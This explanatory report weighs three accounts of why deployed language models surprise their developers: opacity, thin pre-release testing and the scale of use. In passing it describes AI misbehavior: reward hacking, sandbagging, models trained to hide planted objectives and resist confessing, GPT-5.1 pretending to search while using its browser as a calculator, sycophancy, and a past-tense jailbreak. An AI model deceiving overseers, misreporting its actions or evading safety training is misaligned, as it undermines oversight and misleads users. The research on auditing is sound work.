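# Why AI models surprise their developers after release: opacity, thin testing or scale

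## What counts as a post-release surprise, and how to tell the explanations apart

Developers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before releasing them, but users still find things the tests did not show, such as an odd verbal habit or an unadvertised ability. A *post-release surprise* is a behavior or ability of a model that its developer did not know of, or did not expect to matter, when it released the model.

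There are three competing explanations for post-release surprises. The first is *opacity*, meaning that nobody understands a model's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do on untested inputs. The second is that testing before release is too short and covers too little. The third is scale, meaning that millions of users try far more inputs than any test can cover.

Which explanation is right affects what anyone should do next. If surprises come from opacity, each one is evidence that nobody can verify what a trained system will do, and good test results are less reliable than they look. If they come from thin testing, spending more time and money on testing would prevent them. If they come from scale, even careful testing will miss some, so effort should go into monitoring models after release and withdrawing them quickly.

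None of these ideas is new. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can forecast how well a bigger model will do on average but not which particular things it will do, so they may release it without knowing how it responds to inputs nobody has tried. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) observes that experts cannot yet interpret the models' inner workings and that brief interactions with the models are often misleading. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists all these factors as separate problems: researchers cannot reliably explain outputs, competition puts speed in conflict with safety, and testing cannot anticipate every way a model may fail.

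### How a language model gets its behavior

An ordinary program does what its programmers wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a video game character who speaks a line because a human put it there. A language model has no such lines written into it. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Training adjusts billions of these weights until the outputs improve.

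Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the next word badly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller collection of good answers, written by people or by existing models.

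Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is the *reward signal*, and there are usually several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like the answer. How much each signal counts also shapes the final model.

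Developers influence how a model behaves without specifying it directly. They choose the data, the sample answers and the scores, and training finds weights that do well by those measures. Amodei likens this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the water, sunlight and trellis but nobody can work out the exact shape beforehand. Scores also capture only part of what developers want, so training can strengthen features that nobody meant to reward. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes models as learning their own strategies for solving problems, which developers cannot read directly from the finished system. *Interpretability* research tries to recover these strategies by explaining a model's behavior from its internal computations.

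### What developers check before release

*Pre-release evaluation* covers every check on a model before the public gets it. OpenAI's 2025 description of its routine gives a fair idea of the usual stages. Automated test sets measure mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Staff who know the intended behavior well talk to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests focus on harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. For its most advanced models, the company also checks whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and arranges *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Finally, a small number of users receive the new model in an A/B test, and the company compares their ratings and usage patterns with those for the old one.

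These checks can detect different things. A test set measures only what its writers thought to ask about. An expert talking with the model can notice something that has no name yet, but forms an impression rather than a measurement. The A/B test covers real use, but it yields mostly thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and counts, which reveal little about the content of the answers. A model could do well on all of them and still have a conspicuous habit that none was designed to detect.

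Outside evaluators are also limited by the *access window*, the time they have with a model before its release. At big launches, developers publish a *system card*, a document that reports the model's tests and known risks. Researchers studying surprises can also use the card as a dated record of what the developer knew.

### Kinds of surprise

Whether a behavior counts as a post-release surprise depends on what the developer knew. A trivial quirk counts if the developer missed it, but a flaw described in the system card does not, even if it shocks the public. Risk research has also treated surprise as relative to what people knew. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguished extreme events that nobody knew of, events that other people knew of, and events that people had judged too improbable to happen. For language models, it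 is more useful to divide surprises by what happened during testing.

Some behavior gets through testing because nobody looked for it, and such behavior isn't always rare. For example, OpenAI's models began putting goblins into their metaphors, a habit no test covered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward signal.

Other behavior is too rare to appear in tests. The relevant quantity here is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behavior when the model answers it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to calculate the risk across many prompts. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

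1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behavior, a test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of showing it, while a billion queries would produce it about 1,000 times. Both sizes are realistic, since Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and traffic to released models at billions a day.

Another kind of surprise is behavior that testers noticed but the developer discounted. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model even though some expert testers had found that it "felt" slightly off. The definition includes the words "or did not expect to matter" to cover such cases. The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp, and a case can change category as more information about it becomes public.

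Surprising abilities also differ from surprising behavior, a distinction Bengio and colleagues draw between capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (how it tends to behave). The best-known surprises about ability came from making models larger. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a version with 13 billion and 80 percent for the full model with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues use these figures to show how abruptly an ability can appear. Such a jump surprises people who extrapolate from smaller models, but it becomes a post-release surprise only if nobody thinks to test the finished model on addition before release. A better example of a post-release surprise, also from Ganguli and colleagues, is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. Its players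 found inputs that made it discuss any topic at all.

Ability and conduct call for different evidence. One clear demonstration proves an ability, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the tester may have prompted it badly. For conduct, the evidence that matters is mostly frequency. Nearly any chatbot can flatter its user on request, so a developer needs to know how often it does so unasked. Tests of conduct are also the most vulnerable to *evaluation awareness*, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test.

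### Three answers to partly different questions

The three explanations can all be true of one case, though much of the argument over surprises treats them as straightforward rivals. Opacity explains why developers could not deduce the behavior, thin testing explains why testers did not observe it, and scale explains why users did.

The explanations also depend on each other. If developers could work out a model's behavior from its weights, they would have much less need to observe it, and the amount of testing would matter less. Because they can't, they rely almost entirely on observation. Opacity is therefore a background condition of every surprise, which weakens it as an explanation of any particular one. Developers understand a model's insides equally badly whether testing catches a fault or misses it, so something else must explain why some faults are caught and others are missed.

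Ordinary software gives another reason to doubt that opacity explains these surprises, because bugs reach users even though programmers can read every line of the code. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that software testers already use the kind of statistics the paper applies to AI, which estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a kind not seen before. Defenders of the opacity explanation can fairly reply that a programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty line and prove that the repair works, but this concerns what happens after the discovery more than why the discovery came late.

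Thin testing and scale are harder to tell apart, because in both explanations the testers saw too little. Jones and colleagues distinguish between tests that miss a failure because the prompts differ from what users type and tests that miss it because there are too few prompts, even if they are realistic. Better test design fixes the mismatch, but it can only partly make up for having too few prompts when use after release is many orders of magnitude larger than testing.

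### A test for single cases

For a documented surprise, the useful question is what would have prevented it. Three changes are worth imagining, each on its own, with everything else as it was:

- **Better understanding alone.** The developer has a good account of the model's internal workings, but runs the same tests with the same people.
- **More testing time and staff alone.** Understanding is as poor as before, but more testers have longer to decide what to probe and to follow up anything odd.
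- **A larger sample of ordinary use alone.** The same team, with the same tools for reading transcripts, gets the model's responses to far more everyday conversations before release.

If one of these would have been enough, the case supports the matching explanation, whether opacity, thin testing or scale. But if a sample small enough for developers to collect already would have been enough, the case supports thin testing as well as scale. It supports scale alone only if the sample would have had to cover nearly all real use.

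Developers can collect such a sample in practice. In *deployment simulation*, a developer replays real past conversations with an unreleased model to see how it would respond. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They divide the task into collecting enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehavior in them. Collecting more transcripts won't expose a habit that neither staff nor software would recognize as a fault.

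Their work also includes a case that shows how to apply the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have surfaced this before release, so a larger sample would have been enough. For a later model, GPT-5.4, they measured the behavior at about 35 per 100,000 turns of conversation, which gives 1,000 ordinary turns roughly a 30 percent chance of containing an instance. More testers might well have found it too, if one of them had thought to compare the model's answers with its browser activity. The case therefore supports thin testing as the explanation and counts against any claim that only the whole public could have found the fault. But it is one fairly common behavior, examined in retrospect, and Williams and colleagues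 call the evidence limited. They add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

Li and colleagues prove that if testers keep drawing tasks from the real pattern of use, the chance that the next task reveals a new kind of failure never rises and eventually approaches zero. This decline can be slow. In records of AI coding sessions that they sorted into 538 kinds of failure, their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10 percent. The guarantee also requires testers to know how their sample differs from real use, which is difficult when people find new uses.

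Extra staff contribute ideas about what to try. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Someone could discover that without a large sample or special equipment.

Nobody can test directly whether a better understanding of the model's internals would have prevented the surprise, because that understanding does not exist. The nearest substitute is to ask what it took to explain the behavior afterwards. If investigators found the cause from outputs and training records, then a lack of knowledge about the internals was probably not why developers missed it. This inference is imperfect, since investigators know what they are looking for and developers did not. If only interpretability work could find the cause, that is real support for the opacity explanation.

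Each explanation thus leads one to expect a different record:

| Explanation | How common is the behavior? | Could testers have found it? | What did it take to explain it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Common or rare | Only by happening on the right input, since nothing told them where to look | Study of the model's internal computations |
| Thin testing | Common enough to show in a test of feasible size | Yes, with known methods and more time, staff or realistic prompts | Outputs, training records and a look at what the tests left out |
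| Scale | Very rare, or confined to unusual conversations | Not with any sample they could afford | The conversations that set it off, and a count of how often they occur |

The frequency column is the most useful one for telling thin testing apart from scale. Opacity is compatible with any frequency, so the verdict on it rests mainly on the last column. Several of the imagined changes may each have been enough to prevent a given surprise, in which case the evidence supports more than one explanation. Sometimes none would have been enough. If testers had already noticed the behavior and the developer released the model anyway, the developer might have responded the same way to more observations, and the fault then lies in how it weighed what it knew.

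## The view that surprises show developers do not understand their models

Most researchers accept that language models are opaque but disagree about how this relates to surprises after release. According to the strong version of the opacity view, a surprise shows that the developer never understood the model, and more testing would have caught one fault without giving the developer that understanding.

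### How its holders argue

An early version of this view is based on the observation that developers can forecast a model's average performance but not its particular abilities. Bowman recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance from small models that together used about 0.1 percent of the final model's resources. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so skill at that task can jump while the average changes smoothly.

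A model also accepts text on any subject, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to ask. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models tasks they weren't built for. The models worked as simple recommendation systems, and larger ones did better. The team also had models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers oppose using models for this, and chose the task to show how a harmful ability can develop without anyone looking for it.

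Bowman's main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model does better on a hard problem by writing out its steps. Researchers didn't discover that GPT-3 could do this until several months after its broad release. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt can be enough to make a model solve whole categories of problems that it otherwise fails. Bowman concludes that no known evaluation or analysis can rule out a surprise of this sort, and compares training a larger model to buying a mystery box. Bowman also doesn't expect much from examining a model's internals, because a model has hundreds of billions of connections and a precise explanation of its behavior would be too complex for any human to follow.

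The GPT-3 example supports Bowman's conclusion better than it supports the opacity explanation. The discovery required a good idea about prompting but no knowledge of GPT-3's internals, so a tester who had the idea sooner could have made the discovery before release.

Amodei argues that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict harmful behavior, and so struggle to rule it out. For example, the only way to discover a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into doing what its safety training forbids, is currently to try it successfully. Someone who could read the mechanisms might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Amodei calls this degree of ignorance almost unprecedented in the history of technology, but bet in April 2025 that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would work like a medical scan, able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

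Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are far more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), relays their comparison of developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behavior. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares directly linked this lack of understanding to surprises, saying that the field is creating AIs that do things nobody asked for or wanted.

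The book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be to control superhuman AI. Kraus objects to their larger argument about superhuman AI. But explaining today's surprises requires only that modern chatbots be fundamentally opaque, and Kraus agrees that they are.

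### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Training produces a model's behavior, and nobody writes it.
2. Nobody has an account of a finished model's workings good enough to predict its response to an input that nobody has tried.
3. Developers therefore know a model only through the responses they have seen.
4. Users enter things unlike anything the developers tried.
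5. With a good account of the workings, the developers would have foreseen the behavior that surprised them.

The conclusion is that surprises happen because developers do not understand their models.

The claim that nobody has such an account has had few serious challengers. One was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which in 2023 told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later acknowledged that the statement was untrue.

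The first four steps establish only that surprises are possible. The argument depends on step 5, the claim that developers who understood their models would have foreseen the surprises. Without that step, the developers' ignorance might not be what causes their surprise. For example, a driver who doesn't know how an engine works may also be lost, but learning about engines won't help the driver find the way.

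### What tests can show without a theory

Suppose a company buys a program whose code it cannot read. The program takes a year and returns the number of days in February. It might use the full calendar rule, under which years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. Or it might use only the simpler rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The two rules give the same answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so the company could test all of those years, however many times, and find no error without learning which rule the program uses. For 2100, the simpler rule gives 29 days, but the correct answer is 28.

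Anyone who could read the program would see the mistake at once and know which year to try. Without reading it, the company can conclude that the program works for years like those it tested. To extend that conclusion to 2100, it needs some reason beyond the successful tests to think the program treats 2100 the same way. The statistical guarantee that Li and colleagues proved for AI testing has the same limit, since it holds only for tasks that follow the pattern of use the testers sampled.

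Language models are harder to test than the calendar program because nobody knows which inputs they will treat alike. The feature that matters in the calendar program is whether the year ends a century, but in a prompt it could be as slight as the tense of a verb, as the past-tense jailbreak shows. A developer who has tested thousands of harmful requests in the present tense might reasonably think they had covered the subject.

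Still, a tester who knew about calendars would have tested the year 2100 without reading the program's code. Knowing the task well can substitute for knowing how the program works, at least for faults that someone can imagine in advance. A surprise therefore supports the argument only to the extent that no one would have thought of the fault.

### Circuits and training

"Understanding" a model can mean different things, though holders of this view often speak of it as one. A developer may be unable to explain the model's circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a step of its processing. Or the developer may be unable to explain which training data and rewards lead to which habits. Bowman treats these as separate problems, listing the lack of reliable ways to steer a model apart from the inability to interpret its inner workings.

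Researchers who study circuits examine *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They look for *features*, patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can name. In Amodei's example of features working together, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believes even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. When he wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits.

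The research lab Transluce explained and corrected one surprising error by looking inside a model. Many models were answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce examined a small model as it answered the question and found strong activity in places that usually respond to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the team suppressed the activity in those places, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but says that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The work also came after people on the internet had found and shared the error, so it did not prevent the surprise.

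Ignorance of a model's inner workings does not by itself produce surprises, because developers could still know from experience what their training tends to produce. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg observes that a person can plant, water and weed a tomato without any idea how the plant works. His point is about ignorance, but gardeners can still predict that a tomato seed will grow into a tomato plant, because people have grown tomatoes many times. AI developers often lack this kind of knowledge too, because they keep changing the data and the rewards. The effects of those changes can spread a long way, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.

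Developers know exactly how the training algorithm adjusts each weight, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the wrong level of explanation. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds needs to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Similarly, a developer can know every rule for updating the weights without knowing that rewarding a certain style of answer will fill a model's metaphors with goblins.

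Interpretability addresses ignorance about circuits, but learning how training produces behavior takes different work. A developer can train models on different data and rewards, compare the results and keep good records, all without examining the models' internals. OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reward signal, so that surprise is evidence of ignorance about training. It is much weaker evidence about whether a map of the model's circuits would have helped.

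### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can test step 5 on a small scale with an experiment called an auditing game. One group trains a fault into a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is. If people who can study the model's internals do better than people who can only talk to it, this is some evidence that understanding a model helps people foresee its behavior.

Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and the researchers trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. This modestly supports the opacity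 view. It shows that the tools helped some teams, but not that those teams needed them, and it concerns a single model that everyone involved knew had something wrong with it.

A game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, also supports the opacity view. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Testing from outside failed here, but the evidence for the opacity view would be stronger if tools that read models' internals had reliably succeeded.

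Games with human teams are hard to repeat because people can't search again for a secret they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent does the searching. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some are common complaints about chatbots, such as flattering users, agreeing with their mistakes or inventing citations. Others are more unusual, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

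To plant each behavior, the researchers trained some copies on conversations that display it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a method that also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

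The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator found the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside the model:

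- **Text completion** drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text. It succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs.
- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and succeeded in 53.2 percent.
- **Prefilling** fixes the first words of the model's answer and lets it carry on from there, with 51.6 percent.

In all three, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator used the same techniques without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone. It often used them poorly, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from trying many different inputs, which requires no theory of the model.

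Another five tools read the model's activations or changed them. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features that people can label. The logit lens decodes the predictions a model has formed partway through its processing. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The remaining two, called steering tools, add a pattern to the activations to push the model toward honesty or confession. Their average effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

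| How the behavior was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a tool that uses internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive examples | Success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
| Conversations | Evasive examples | Almost no change |
| Documents | Evasive examples and penalties | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Evasive examples and penalties | Success fell by 3.8 points |

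On this benchmark, tools that read a model's internals did not beat the best tools that work from outside, even on the models where the internal tools helped most. No tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalized for confessing.

The results for individual behaviors are more mixed. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Access to the internals helped here, as the opacity view would predict, but text completion and prefilling, two tools that don't use the internals, each succeeded in 15 runs. Another behavior was to give only positive feedback to people who worked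 at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped find it. User sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model, because the imaginary users the model wrote kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

People who hold the opacity view have a good answer to these results. AuditBench compares tools, none of which amounts to understanding, and one would expect the tools to be poor if nobody understands the models. In one case the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming. This was the right area, since the model was faking solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The investigator had this evidence from inside the model but no account of what it meant. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the faking.

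If that answer is right, the AuditBench results don't count against the view, but they also cannot support the claim that understanding a model helps developers predict its behavior. The results favor spending the last weeks before a release on trying more varied prompts.

The benchmark could overstate or understate how well internal tools find hidden faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves fairly readable traces inside a model, so the planted behaviors may have been easier for the tools to detect than faults that arise by accident. The investigator also knew there was a planted behavior to find. Developers checking a new model before release don't know whether there is anything to find, and the hard part for them may be thinking of what to look for. On the other hand, a more capable investigator might use the same tools better.

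### Whether the models are opaque at all

Some critics deny that neural networks are "black boxes". Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, calls them "white boxes" because developers can read and change everything in them. In Belrose's comparison, brains are the black boxes, because no one can record every neuron in a living brain or adjust its connections one by one. Parents and teachers still manage to raise mostly decent people, and AI developers have a much stronger tool in gradient descent, which calculates how to change every weight to improve the model on whatever measure the developer specifies. Belrose argues that no part of the model escapes this procedure, so it would tend to remove even a secret plan to do harm. Belrose and Quintin Pope later developed the argument in the essay "AI is easy to control".

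Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), suggests dropping the box metaphors because each side is right about something different. Developers can view and adjust all the weights. But if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". A commenter on Byrnes's essay thought it would take less than a decade. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* likewise says that having the weights gives some reason for hope, but describes a "huge gap" between having them and understanding them, and describes interpretability research as slow.

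Gradient descent improves a model on "whatever measure the developer specifies", as Belrose argues, but a surprise usually involves something nobody measured. OpenAI had complete access to its models' weights, and the models still learned to mention goblins during training.

Belrose also challenges the opacity view more directly, arguing that it should not be hard to predict what values a reward signal will produce in training, because they will be the obvious ones. If so, developers would have the gardener's kind of knowledge and would not need to understand a model's circuits. This may hold for broad traits, since rewarding helpful answers does generally produce helpful assistants. But it fails for the goblins, which nobody at OpenAI predicted from the reward, and surprises are largely side effects of this kind.

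Belrose similarly questions whether abilities appear suddenly, citing a reanalysis that found them gradual and predictable when researchers used appropriate measures. That would weaken one of the examples Ganguli and colleagues rely on. But such measures would not have helped anyone foresee chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3, because a developer has to think of an ability before choosing a measure for it.

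Fully readable software surprises its makers too. Byrnes answers that such surprises don't last, since the people who work on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can usually explain its odd behavior quickly, often within minutes. But step 5 of the argument concerns prediction. Deep Blue's engineers knew what every number in it meant, but they still had to run the program to learn which move it would play against Kasparov, because the move depended on more combinations than they could work through. So a full account of a language model's components might help developers explain surprises sooner without preventing most of them. To prevent them, developers would also need to be able to use it to calculate what the components do together on inputs they have not chosen. No writer who holds the view has shown that such an account is possible for a system of this size.

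### Whether interpretability can supply the missing understanding

Some of the strongest doubts come from within interpretability research. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, argues against his earlier belief that looking inside models is a realistic way to make very advanced AI safe with high reliability. Supporters of that belief correctly point out that a deceptive model could behave well whenever anyone was watching. Nanda thinks they fail to examine interpretability as critically, though its tools also have errors. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to be highly reliable for superhuman AI without a breakthrough, though he is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

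One of Nanda's reasons applies directly to surprises. Finding a mechanism in a model proves that it is there, but failing to find one proves very little, because the search may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would need to understand to rule out a behavior, and whether even 99.99 percent would be enough. A reader of Nanda's essay suggested that people who understood 99.9 percent of a model could discard the rest and run only the part they understood. Nanda answered that this part would probably include a long tail of small rules of thumb, and that he doesn't know what might emerge from combining many things that each make sense alone. Readable software presents the same difficulty. Another reader doubted that the question would arise soon, saying that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they address.

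Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that years of trying to explain models through their internal mechanisms have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They note that Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders in March 2025, a month before Amodei published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. Later that year Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now preferred problems where it could test its methods on present-day models.

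These doubts strengthen the opacity view's claim that nobody understands the models, since even specialists are giving up on a complete account. But they also make it less useful to say that a developer who had such an account would have foreseen the surprise, because the account is so hard to get. Amodei can treat each surprise as a reason to invest in interpretability because he expects the work to produce results within years. If Nanda is right, developers will keep releasing models they cannot fully explain and will have to combine several imperfect checks. Nanda would include interpretability among them because it can sometimes catch a problem that behavioral tests miss.

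## The view that pre-release testing is too short and too thin

Developers have to rely on testing, and people who hold this view think most surprises come from doing too little of it. Competition pushes companies to release quickly, which cuts the time and staff for pre-release evaluation. Users then find behavior that a competent tester would have found with a few more weeks.

People who hold this view claim that companies test too little and that more testing would have caught the surprises. There is good evidence that outside testers get little time, but much weaker evidence that more time would have prevented particular surprises. The nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether more time helps comes from medicine.

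### The 2025 report of shortened testing

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one person said the tests did not reveal dangerous capabilities until two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A current tester called the new pace "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

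The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons. Doing this properly means fine-tuning a model on specialist data to see how dangerous it becomes, which requires custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such testing only with older, less capable models.

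OpenAI replied that automated testing had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and it follows best practices and documents them.

Automation partly makes up for a short testing period. A computer can run thousands of test questions in hours, so counting calendar days exaggerates what testers lost. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already written.

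Slow, exploratory testing of GPT-4 found a danger that a standard set of chemistry questions would probably have missed, because the danger came from combining the model with other tools. Andrew White, a chemist on the outside red team, told the Financial Times (2023) that he had used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. OpenAI could then act on this before the wider release.

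The two-month figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from an anonymous source, and the accounts leave out which capabilities took that long to find and how intensively people were testing. GPT-4 was also new to everyone, whereas the people who tested o3 had two more years of experience with such models. The figure does show that useful discoveries can come long after the first week, but not that finding a dangerous capability takes at least two months.

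### How long outside testers get

Developers rarely publish how long their own staff spent testing a model, so the public record is mostly about outside evaluators. These include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can work on their own; Apollo Research, which studies deception by models; and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for their governments.

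The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators often get much less, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

The table below gives the access windows for some prominent models. The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 come from their system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, and SecureBio reported its own dates for GPT-5.5. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are less reliable because they come from quotations of METR's report and Anthropic's system card in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked. For late 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*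 (Ticong, 2026) reports a refusal of access, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation without giving its length.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Access before release | Approximate weekdays (EU Code: 20) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited red team | Six months | 130 | Financial Times |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
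| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | 11 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK institute | Less than a week | Under 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US center | One week | 5 | miclchen |
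| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | None | 0 | Ticong |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Length not given | Unknown | METR |

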